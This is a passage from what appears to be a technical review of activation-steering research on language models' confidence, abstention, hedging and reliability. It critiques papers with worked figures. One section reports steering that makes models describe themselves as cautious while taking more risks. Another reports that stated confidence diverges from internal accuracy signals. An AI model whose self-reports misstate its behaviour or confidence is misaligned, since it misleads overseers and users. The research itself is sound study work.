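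The way the researchers chose the trials is a bigger problem. In the high-confidence group, Gemma gave the best real option an average of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12. In the low-confidence group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma was close to abstaining on those questions. The average margin between the best real option and abstaining differs by 0.50 between the groups, and 0.15 of that comes from the abstain option. The vector therefore partly represents how close the model is to writing "5", the abstain option, and the edit is applied where the model is about to write a digit. A direction that only lowered the score of "5" would also reduce abstention, without making the model surer of the facts. The same doubt arose about the direction that turned LOW labels into HIGH ones.

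Kumaran and colleagues deliberately built the vector in the setting where they would use it. This is common practice, and it is sensible if the aim is to control abstention. But they claim that confidence *causes* abstention, and to support that claim, the vector should come from a measure of confidence that doesn't already include abstaining.

### Higher confidence or a lower threshold?

Steering could reduce abstention by raising the model's confidence or by making it answer at a lower level of confidence. The researchers tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate quantities. Here there were two:

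- M₁, the change in the best option's confidence minus the change in the abstain option's confidence
- M₂, the change in the decision rule, measured as how much more or less likely the model is to abstain at the same confidence in the best option

With X as the steering strength, they fitted

M₁ = a₁X and M₂ = a₂X

logit P(abstain) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

a₁ measures how much steering changes M₁, and b₁ measures how much M₁ changes abstention, so the effect that passes through M₁ is their product, a₁b₁, which was −0.55. The total effect, from a regression on X alone, was −0.82, so shifted confidence accounts for 67.1% of it. The effect through the changed decision rule was −0.22, or 26.2% of the total.

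Adding the remaining direct effect (c′ = −0.32, or another 39%) brings the sum of these percentages to about 132%, so they aren't shares of a whole. As the paper notes, effects in a logistic regression don't add up exactly.

M₁ is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained exactly when the margin m was negative, and M₁ is the change in that margin. Without steering, the average confidence was 0.37 for the best option and 0.25 for abstaining, a margin of 0.12. Each unit of strength moved the margin by about 0.11, so a strength of −2 lowered the average to about −0.1, which favors abstaining. The analysis therefore confirms that steering changed the probabilities that determine the choice, but this was almost certain to be true. A vector that only changed the score of "5" would also work largely through M₁.

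Choices alone can't settle the matter either. Suppose the model abstains when its confidence C is below a threshold T, and steering adds δ to its confidence on every question. It then abstains when

C + δ < T, which is the same as C < T − δ

Raising confidence by δ and lowering the threshold by δ therefore lead to the same choices. To tell them apart, one would need to steer the model on a prompt that doesn't offer abstention and measure its confidence.

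### Directions found before the model could abstain

Kumaran's later study of Gemma 4 31B removes much of the problem. The steering vectors came from activations recorded right after the model's answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. One vector was the difference between activations from the 100 trials with the highest stated confidence and those from the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran built another the same way, using calibrated token probabilities instead of stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that mattered, so Kumaran removed the shared component from each.

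Pushing towards low confidence with what remained of the stated-confidence vector still made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of the questions to begin with. The rest of the token-probability vector also changed how often the model abstained. Since the model had not yet seen an abstain option when Kumaran recorded the activations, these vectors can't simply encode a preference for that option's label. These results are therefore better evidence than the original experiment that confidence affects the decision.

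*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* studies a larger model and also starts from uncertainty about the answer. It finds directions associated with uncertainty in the model's token scores on factual multiple-choice questions, then tests them when the model has to state its confidence or decide whether to delegate a question. The directions carry over to both tasks and to other datasets, and steering along them changes how often the model delegates. The paper also reports that the directions acquire "abstention-related output semantics", so part of the effect may come from making words about abstaining more likely.

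Ablating the directions gave weaker and more selective evidence than steering did. The paper concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. Other directions may hold the same information, as several token positions did in the tracing experiments. In a similar result for correctness, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) found that ablating individual sparse autoencoder features had negligible causal effects. Steering can also have a larger effect than ablation because it can push an activation further along a direction than it would normally go, while ablation can only remove what is there. A large steering effect therefore shows that the model responds to a direction, but not how much it normally relies on it.

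Stated confidence and delegation also seem to be connected during training. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, training Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to delegate also improved the match between its stated confidence and its uncertainty about the answer, even though the training labels covered only whether to answer or delegate. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the model's stated confidence but had little effect on the accuracy of its answers.

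### More answers, not better ones

Changing a model's confidence is different from improving its answers. In the abstention experiment, the strongest push towards high confidence raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, compared with the strongest push towards low confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Converted to outcomes per 100 questions, the figures are as follows:

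| Steering | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 | 59.2% |
| None (all 1,000 questions) | 41.6 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 57.1% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 | 53.7% |

(The paper gives 60.5% for the middle row. This appears to come from subtracting the wrong answers from 100%, instead of the abstentions, to get the share answered.)

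Between the top and bottom rows, Gemma answers 59.5 more questions per 100 and gets 30.1 more right. About half of the extra answers are therefore right, compared with 59% of the answers it gives when most cautious. Abstention removes slightly worse answers than it keeps, but the selection is poor compared with perfect selection, which would remove all the wrong answers and no right ones.

Whether more caution is useful depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores zero. The cautious setting then totals 19.8 − 13.7c and the bold one 49.9 − 43.1c, which are equal when c is about 1. If the penalty is half a point, the bold setting is better, at 28.4 against 13.0. If it is two points, both totals are negative, and the best policy is never to answer. More steering can't solve this unless the model's confidence separates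 right from wrong answers better, because errors made with high confidence stay above the threshold and still reach the user.

The activations that Kumaran and colleagues steered don't seem to contain much better information about correctness. A probe for correctness at the token before the answer had an AUROC of only 0.59. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found that the direction for the decision to abstain was almost orthogonal to the direction for correctness (cosine −0.01). Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. After Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49) in the models that answer without reasoning first. Steering a model along such a direction changes how willing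 it is to give an answer but has little effect on whether the answer is right.

Steering along a direction related to correctness can improve the answers themselves, which lowering a threshold can't do. Cho and colleagues got a small gain on TruthfulQA this way.

### Probed and stated confidence

A model that states 90% confidence in answers that are usually wrong may lack information about its own accuracy, or it may have that information but not use it when it states a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues for the second explanation. Miao and Ungar gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B three kinds of prompt, which asked the model to solve a problem, to rate its confidence without solving it, or to do both.

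For the solving prompt, they sampled 50 answers per question and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, projections onto the probe's direction correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

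A low cosine alone doesn't show that two signals are separate, so Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and again predicted stated confidence from the activations. They could still explain 96% to 99% as much of its variance as before. When they instead removed the directions that best predicted stated confidence, 72% to 96% of the explained variance in accuracy remained. The activations therefore contain information about accuracy that is largely unrelated to stated confidence.

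The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. Computed as differences of means, the two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. The paper calls this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect", but the name doesn't fit. The combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so something about the request itself must cause the reversal.

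To build a vector for changing the stated number, Miao and Ungar added notes to the rating prompt, telling the model either to assume it was probably wrong or to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation of the low-confidence runs from that of the high-confidence runs, then averaged the results over questions. The subtraction removes differences in topic and difficulty. It doesn't remove differences between the notes, as the paper suggests, because the notes are what distinguish the runs. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious or bold.

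It controls the stated number well, though at much higher strengths than in the abstention experiment. A strength of 0.75 here means 75% of the activation's average length, compared with at most 6% for Gemma. The table shows the average stated confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the expected calibration error before and after the correction described below. All figures are percentages.

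| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength 0.75 | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Vectors built on MATH also changed stated confidence on other datasets, although by very different amounts. Over the same range of strengths, average stated confidence on TriviaQA rose from 6.0% to 76.5% for Llama but only from 52.7% to 64.3% for Qwen.

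A single strength can't correct every question, since the model may be too confident about one and too doubtful about another. Miao and Ungar therefore set the strength separately for each question. The accuracy probe supplies a target, which they convert to a probability using labeled questions. They also measure f(α), the average confidence the model states at strength α, and invert it:

α_q = f⁻¹(target for question q)

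For example, Llama's average stated confidence on MATH is 37.4% at a strength of −0.25 and 29.3% at −0.50. If the probe estimates a 30% chance of success on a question, a straight line between those points gives a strength of about −0.48. For a target of 60%, the strength is about 0.33. The result will be only roughly right for any one question, because f is an average over many.

This greatly reduced the calibration error for all three models, but the improvement comes from the probe, because steering makes the model print a number close to the one the probe has already calculated. The paper doesn't compare the steered number with the probe's own calibrated output, so we don't know whether steering is any better than showing the user that output. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on individual questions also fell, from 40.0 to 9.3 percentage points for Mistral. This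 is more convincing than the drop in calibration error, which can be low even if a model states the same confidence every time.

The correction doesn't make the answers more accurate, because the model solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run. Miao and Ungar also steered the model in runs where it both rated its confidence and solved the problem. In those runs, accuracy fell more when stated confidence changed more.

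Users of closed models can't steer activations, but they face the same gap between a model's uncertainty and its stated confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, reports that open and closed frontier models largely fail to express their own uncertainty faithfully. Telling the model in a system prompt that it has good metacognition helped consistently, as did training that also rewarded accurate self-assessment.

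### Talking about risk and taking it

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction that changes what a model says about itself also changes its behavior to match. Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters played two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, in which continuing can earn more but risks a loss. They also filled in two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks in everyday life. The researchers added each direction at the same layers and strengths in the games and the questionnaires, which they ran separately so that neither could influence the other.

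They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The table gives each group's median effect on risk-taking in the games and on the questionnaires, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. An effect had to exceed 3.5 standard deviations to count.

| Source of the direction | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
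| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions and profiles made the models describe themselves as bolder in 31 of 40 tests, but in 40 other tests they never changed the models' choices enough to pass. Directions from the models' own choices changed what the models chose enough to pass all 16 tests on the games, but had little effect on the questionnaires. Even these directions don't represent a general appetite for risk, because only 7% of the effect carried over from one game to the other.

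Instructions appear to be an exception, since they affected both, but an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also favors large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and response format, and removed them from the steering vectors. Vectors built from instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on the games, compared with 74% for vectors built from the models' own choices. Wang and colleagues could have used the same control to check how much of their direction's effect on the labels came from the word HIGH.

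The directions that move the games and those that move the questionnaires are largely separate. Removing one kind from the other left 92% to 102% of the effects. The researchers could therefore combine a direction B for behaviour with a direction S for self-report,

v ∝ (1 − β)B ± βS

and choose the sign. With a plus, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. With a minus, they moved in opposite directions in 77%, and in 69% to 89% depending on the model. A model steered this way can describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

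The separation between self-report and behaviour isn't complete. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions from the hidden states at every layer and token, instead of from the steering vector, much more of the effect disappeared. Self-report and behaviour may share some later processing, but removing so much may also disrupt the model's ability to answer at all. The games also involved only single decisions, so the results may not hold for agents that make many decisions in a row.

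A model's stated confidence seems more closely tied to its decisions than its stated attitude to risk is. In Gemma 4, a direction based on stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, and in Llama 3.3 70B the same directions related to both stated confidence and delegation. This may be because the confidence directions came from the model's assessments of particular answers, while the risk directions came from descriptions of a type of person, unconnected with any choice the model faced. Wang and colleagues' direction, which did change how much a model invested, also came from descriptions, but they were of companies' prospects and so concerned the kind of situation the model was deciding about. Building a direction from general descriptions of hesitant and self-assured people, then measuring its effect on both stated confidence and abstention, could test this explanation.

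## Steering what the model writes

Free text is harder to evaluate than a choice or a number. Steering that turns "It's Bournemouth" into "maybe Bournemouth" changes only the tone, but if the model names another place, or stops naming one, the content has changed too. Evaluators therefore have to score the hedging and separately check what the text claims.

### Scoring hedged language

The easiest score to compute is a count of hedging words, which has the same weaknesses here as in newspapers. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a judge instead. The judge's instructions include sample answers about when a television character becomes a profiler. One has three hedges ("I'm not really sure", "I think" and "may be") and gets a decisiveness score of 0.6 out of 1. Another says that it happens in "either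 the first or second episode" of a season and gets 0.5, although it contains no hedging word. A word count misses this doubt because it lies in the range of possibilities, as in the forecast that sales could drop 5%–30%.

Readers disagree about what number "probably" stands for, which is a different problem for a table that turns such words into numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". The participants estimated the probability Maria had in mind, in steps of 5%. A table that gave each of the 14 phrases tested its most common number would match a randomly chosen reader only 27.6% of the time. That figure overstates the disagreement because it counts near misses as misses. One person's average for a phrase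 was typically about 9 percentage points from the group's. Such a table is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of answers, but not for scoring a single answer.

Seven of the ten language models that Belem and colleagues tested matched the group better than individual people did. But the models' own knowledge influenced the numbers they gave. The six best models gave the same phrases numbers that were 7 points lower on average when a statement was false than when it was true, a much larger gap than people showed. This matters for steering because an edit may make an answer false without changing its "probably". A model judge could then score the answer as more hedged even though the wording is just as confident.

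Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared model judges' ratings with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. On 1,622 hedged answers, GPT-5's root-mean-square error was about 17 points with the decisiveness instructions that Ji and colleagues use, and 14 with simpler ones. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of 7 points, but the comparison favors it because its training ratings came from the same survey as the test. Tao and colleagues also discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings as out of range, which probably removed some real disagreement along with the careless answers.

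Ji and colleagues checked their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, on 50 answers that four of them had rated by hand. The rank correlation was 0.80 between the judge and the average human rating, and 0.73 between the human raters, so the judge seems adequate for measuring averages. However, it was instructed to give a decisiveness of 0 to any answer that avoids the question. A higher uncertainty score can therefore mean either that the model added words like "maybe" or that it avoided the question.

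### A direction from hedged and plain answers

Ji and colleagues define the uncertainty that an answer expresses as

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where P is the claim, U the wording of the answer and C the question. Pr is the probability that a listener would give the claim after reading the answer. The judge's score stands in for this listener.

To find a direction, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, and told the models to hedge when unsure. They selected the questions with the most hedged answers and those with the least, then computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at each layer. They took the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. In the middle and later layers, the directions from the three datasets had high cosine similarity.

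Ji and colleagues scaled each layer's direction to length 1, multiplied it by α and added it to the activations at every token, in layers 15 to 31 for Llama. Positive values of α raised the average expressed uncertainty and negative values lowered it, in all three models and on all three datasets. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. Qwen responded less than the other models because its activations are longer, so the same addition is proportionally smaller.

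A language model judged both the answers used to build the direction and the steered answers, so both sets of scores could reflect some property of the text other than uncertainty. Ji and colleagues therefore built a second direction without the judge, by measuring how close each answer was to phrases such as "Your guess is as good as mine". Steering with this direction had a similar effect on the judge's scores.

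What the direction represents is less clear. The hedged and plain answers belong to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect hard questions or unfamiliar names. Miao and Ungar avoided this problem by comparing runs on the same question. In the correction experiments described below, answers in the hedged group also had to score at least 0.9 for uncertainty. In the judge's examples, the answer with three hedges scores only 0.4 and a non-answer scores 1, so the group must have consisted largely of refusals. The direction may therefore have more to do with declining to answer than with words like "maybe".

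### Confident errors and how steering changes them

Ji and colleagues wanted to use the direction to correct a mismatch between semantic entropy and expressed uncertainty. When Llama-3.1-8B gives a wrong answer to a TriviaQA question, semantic entropy is often high, but the answer contains little or no hedging. The correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA.

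The last figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. If a model answers "I don't know" ten times, semantic entropy is 0 because all ten answers have the same meaning, even though they express as much uncertainty as possible. Llama did this on 31% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.4% on TriviaQA. Ji and colleagues regard these cases as an artifact of semantic entropy, not as a fault in the model.

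Their correction method first uses semantic entropy and expressed uncertainty together to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. It then steers the flagged answers with a strength that depends on the gap between the two:

α = clip(SE / ln 10 − VU, 0, α_max)

SE is the semantic entropy of ten samples, and ln 10 is its largest possible value. The clip function keeps α between 0 and α_max. If SE is 1.84 and VU is 0.1, then α = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. (As printed, the gap can't exceed 1, but α_max is 3 for Qwen, and raising it to 5 changed the results. The experiments presumably rescaled the gap.)

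The following table gives the results as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Hedged errors after | Change in right answers | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | −2.1 | +8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | −1.9 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 8.5 | −0.8 | +5.9 |
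| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 3.5 | −1.2 | +4.0 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, but the models didn't get more answers right. For Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, of which 6.7 became refusals and 3.4 were still wrong but hedged. Refusals also replaced 2.1 points of right answers. Steering therefore mostly made Llama withdraw its answers, whereas it mostly changed Qwen's tone.

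Part of the improvement doesn't depend on the steering direction. When Ji and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with random vectors of the same strength, confident errors fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, more than two-fifths of the drop they got with the real direction. This is possibly because they counted every original error as confident, but counted errors after steering as confident only if they passed a threshold. Any error that was already hedged before steering would then look like an improvement.

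The method also depends on a good estimate of the model's uncertainty. To avoid the sampling, Ji and colleagues tried probes that predict both kinds of uncertainty from the hidden state at the end of the question, but confident errors fell only to 26.8%. No version helps with errors the model repeats every time. Llama consistently treated "a third" as 3 when asked to divide a third by a half, and answered 6. The semantic entropy was 0, so the formula gives a steering strength of 0.

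### One question at several strengths

Ji and colleagues show a model's answers to one question at four steering strengths. The question gives the Hudson and the East River as two of the three rivers around Manhattan and asks for the third, which is the Harlem River.

| Strength | Answer, paraphrased | Change in claims | Change in hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It's the Harlem River. | – | – |
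| 0.14 | I'm unsure about the third river, but it's the Harlem, which some consider a strait. | Adds the remark about the strait | Gains an opening hedge |
| 0.70 | I'm not sure about the third river, but the three are the Hudson, the East and the Harlem. | Drops the remark about the strait | Keeps the hedge |
| 1.4 | I can't verify the third river's name. | Drops the Harlem River | Replaces the hedge with a refusal |

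The two middle answers still name the right river, but both awkwardly combine a hedge with a plain statement of the answer. At a strength of 1.4, the model no longer gives the information the user asked for. A program that counted the word "uncertain" in the original wording would score the four answers 0, 1, 0 and 0, because the third says "not certain" and the fourth says "unable to verify". It would therefore record the most hedging at the weakest positive strength.

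The example does not include a negative strength. The unsteered answer has no hedge for a negative push to remove, so any visible effect would have to be on the content.

Steering can also make a model withhold a correct answer and give an irrelevant reason. When a model was asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, all the sampled answers that the paper prints said Auroras Encore, but they gave different jockeys and finishing times. The semantic entropy score did not separate disagreement about these details from disagreement about the winner, so it rose to 1.83 and the method steered the model towards uncertainty. The model then declined to name the winner on the grounds that it had no access to real-time data, which isn't needed for a race held in 2013.

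### Steering with four kinds of uncertainty

The *U-Space* directions, which come from words of doubt and certainty, should allow more specific edits. A model steered towards ambiguity should point out that a question has two readings, while one steered towards incompleteness should point out that information is missing. *U-Space* tests them one at a time in Qwen3.5-27B, using

h′ = h + λ‖h‖u

where u is the direction for one category and ‖h‖ the length of the activation. The strength λ is therefore a fraction of that length.

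In the first version of the experiment, Braun and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning and added the direction only while the model read the question. In the second, they left reasoning on and steered only a 50-token window in the middle of it. The reasoning before that window was the same with and without steering, so any difference must come from the steering. They report that steering made the model hesitate even on simple questions, and that the ambiguity direction made it lose confidence within the window.

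They tried these strengths on the question:

| Category | Strengths λ |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.04, 0.08, 0.09 |
| Incompleteness | 0.04, 0.08, 0.09 |
| Conflicting evidence | 0.04, 0.06, 0.12 |
| General uncertainty | 0.03, 0.10, 0.17 |

These small fractions can add up because the edit is applied at 23 layers in a row, and each addition stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. If the directions at neighboring layers are similar, a λ of 0.09 could produce a total change of 23 × 0.09, or about twice the activation's original length. For comparison, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's abstention with at most 6% of the length, one layer at a time.

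The evidence for these effects is individual examples from one model. They show that steering can make the model's writing more hesitant, but not how often this happens or how much hedging it adds. More doubt words in the output would also be weak evidence that the directions represent uncertainty, because Braun and colleagues built them to make such words more likely.

One could test whether the four directions change the content in different ways by using a question with which Braun and colleagues illustrated their readings: how many issues a year does a "biweekly" newsletter have? Without steering, Qwen answers 26 and adds that twice a week would mean 104. If steering along the ambiguity direction made Qwen ask which meaning the user intended, but steering along the direction for conflicting evidence did not, that would be good evidence of a specific effect on content. If every direction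 produced "It's unclear, but probably 26", the test would show no difference between their effects.

### Pushing reasoning towards confidence

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, push in the opposite direction, towards higher confidence, and measure whether the final answers improve. Their method, USteer, has no fixed direction. At each token, it applies the model's unembedding matrix to activations in some of the later layers to see which token each of these layers favors. It then computes

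g(z) = (w·z)² / ‖z‖²

where z is the activation, rescaled as it would be before the model's output, and w is the favored token's row in the matrix. A higher g means that the activation points more nearly along w. USteer moves the activation a distance α in the direction that raises g fastest.

As an example without the rescaling, let z = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). Then g = 9/25 = 0.36, and it increases fastest along (0.8, −0.6), so a step of 0.5 in that direction gives (3.4, 3.7) and raises g to 0.46. The step turns the activation towards the token that already ranked first at that layer. This can change the output because the top-ranked token at an earlier layer isn't always the one the model would finally have written.

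The table shows accuracy in percent without and with USteer. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 54.1 | 58.5 → 63.3 | 34.2 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7 → 79.2 | 68.6 → 70.7 | 79.9 → 81.0 | 54.7 → 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.4 → 85.3 | 72.5 → 75.6 | 91.5 → 91.7 | 75.2 → 77.2 |
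| Qwen3-32B | 86.5 → 86.9 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 94.5 → 95.0 | 77.2 → 77.2 |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 cases and was unchanged in the other, but most of the gains are small. Qwen2.5-3B gained one correct answer on AQuA, out of 254 questions. For the two smallest models, Liu and colleagues report 95% intervals of about 6 points either way on StrategyQA and AQuA and 2 to 3 points on the other two datasets, and they acknowledge that they can't draw firm conclusions from these results. They also tuned the strength separately for each dataset. The best evidence comes from repeated sampling on CommonsenseQA, where the smallest model's accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points at all four levels of randomness.

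Liu and colleagues print one pair of answers in which steering changes the content, to a question about why someone who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy. Without steering, Llama picks "kennel", on the grounds that pets live there. With steering, it picks the correct option, "one choice for pet", on the grounds that the person had room for only one. Neither answer hedges, and the steered one begins slightly less firmly, with "should be" instead of "must be". In this example, greater confidence in the next token didn't make the prose sound more confident, so a count of hedges would have missed the effect.

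The gains were largest where the model was least confident. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose by 6.7 points on the least confident quarter of questions and by 2.6 points overall, which implies a gain of about 1.2 points on the other three-quarters. Liu and colleagues warn that USteer may reinforce the model's confident errors. Yu and colleagues' steering vector had a similar limitation, since it favored whichever answer the model already preferred.

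### Steering before the model settles on an answer

The model's confidence also changes within a single answer, so the same edit may work at one token and fail at a later one. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on four reasoning questions. At each token of an answer, they substituted likely alternatives, had the model complete the answer many times, and measured its uncertainty about the outcome at that point by recording how often it reached each final answer.

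They then steered the model towards a particular answer, using the difference between its mean activations in 500 runs that reached that answer and 500 that didn't. They began steering at different tokens and sampled ten continuations from each. Steering success was

(share reaching the target with steering) − (share reaching it without)

In one question, a seller makes a 10% profit on a book at a price of 27.50, and the model must find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Steering towards that answer worked fairly well until the 114th token, where the model wrote "loss". The outcomes then shifted sharply towards a 3% loss, and steering success dropped to nearly zero. Similar sharp changes occurred in the other three questions.

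Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is least certain of its final answer. However, they correlated steering success with the unsteered probability of the target answer, which isn't the same as uncertainty. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64. If the target answer's probability were 95%, the model would be nearly certain, and steering could add at most 5 percentage points. They also chose questions on which the model gave its most common answer in only four to six of ten samples, so the results provide little evidence about questions on which it is sure from the start.

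The failure after "loss" has two possible explanations. The answer may already be fixed in the model's internal state, or the written word may limit what can sensibly follow. One could test which explanation is right by deleting the word and steering again from the token before it. If steering then works, the written word was the obstacle.

Zur and colleagues steered towards an answer, not along an uncertainty direction, so it's unclear whether hedging becomes hard to change at the same point as the answer. A model can add "but I'm not sure" after answering, so its tone may still be easy to change when the content no longer is. Moving the 50-token window of the *U-Space* experiment from before that point to after it would test this.

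Finding the turning point by resampling can take millions of tokens for one answer, so Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the distribution of outcomes from Llama's hidden state at each token. On ten mathematics questions, the probes' error was 0.11 (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction), compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common outcome. Probes on the hidden states of another model, Gemma-2-2B, given the same text, had an error of 0.19. This suggests that most of the information about the outcome was in the text, but Llama's activations added some.

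## How dependable steering is

In the experiments so far, steering changed labels, investments, abstention and stated confidence. Most of the results were averages, often for a single model, and anyone who wants to rely on steering needs to know more than that. A dependable steering vector should meet four demands, all of which an experimenter can test:

- It moves nearly every input in the intended direction.
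- More strength produces more of the effect, without reversals.
- It changes little else.
- It keeps working on new prompts and tasks, and the same recipe works in other models.

Few researchers have tested uncertainty directions this thoroughly, so much of the evidence comes from steering towards other properties, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Suppose a vector changes the log-odds of the answer HIGH for ten statements by these amounts:

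3, 2.5, 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 1, −0.5, −1, −1.5

The average shift is +1, but three statements in ten moved towards LOW. With 500 statements spread out in the same way, the 95% interval for the average would narrow to about 0.87 to 1.13, and three in ten would still move towards LOW. The interval measures how precisely we know the average, not how much the effect varies between statements.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's attitudes and personality. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths and measured how the gap between the two answers' scores changed. In many of the sets where steering had a weak effect, it moved the gap the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

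Some of this variation came from the answer format. A and B were the wanted answer equally often in the training data, but the vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was one particular letter, which differed between datasets. Balancing the labels therefore doesn't remove the kind of doubt raised earlier about the word HIGH. Wang and colleagues' labels weren't balanced, since HIGH always meant uncertain.

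In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. They also found two properties of the training data that predict how well a vector will work.

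One factor linked to dependable steering is whether the training pairs agree, meaning that their activation differences point in similar directions. Datasets whose pairs agreed had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Averaging the differences into one vector can hide disagreement. For example, (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), but so do (6, 0), (1, 5) and (−1, −5), even though (1, 5) and (−1, −5) are nearly at right angles to that average and (−1, −5) points slightly backwards.

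The other predictor is how cleanly the two classes separate when projected onto the vector. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their HIGH and LOW statements separated perfectly along directions from the same set and every label eventually flipped. An experimenter can check both predictors before steering. However, Braun and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and one fairly old model, and a small change in the scores may not change the answer.

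### Too much strength, or too little

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts while the models responded to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. Stronger steering always made the responses less relevant. In the later layers it also raised the concept score, but in the earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell.

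A fall at high strength is easy to explain, because a badly disturbed model writes nonsense. The reversal at strength 1 in the portfolio test is harder to explain this way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible clue. It compared 23 ways of controlling a model and found that some weak edits improved scores on unrelated tests, while reversing the direction removed or reversed the gains. Weak steering can evidently have specific effects on things other than its target.

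### Probing and steering at equal side effect

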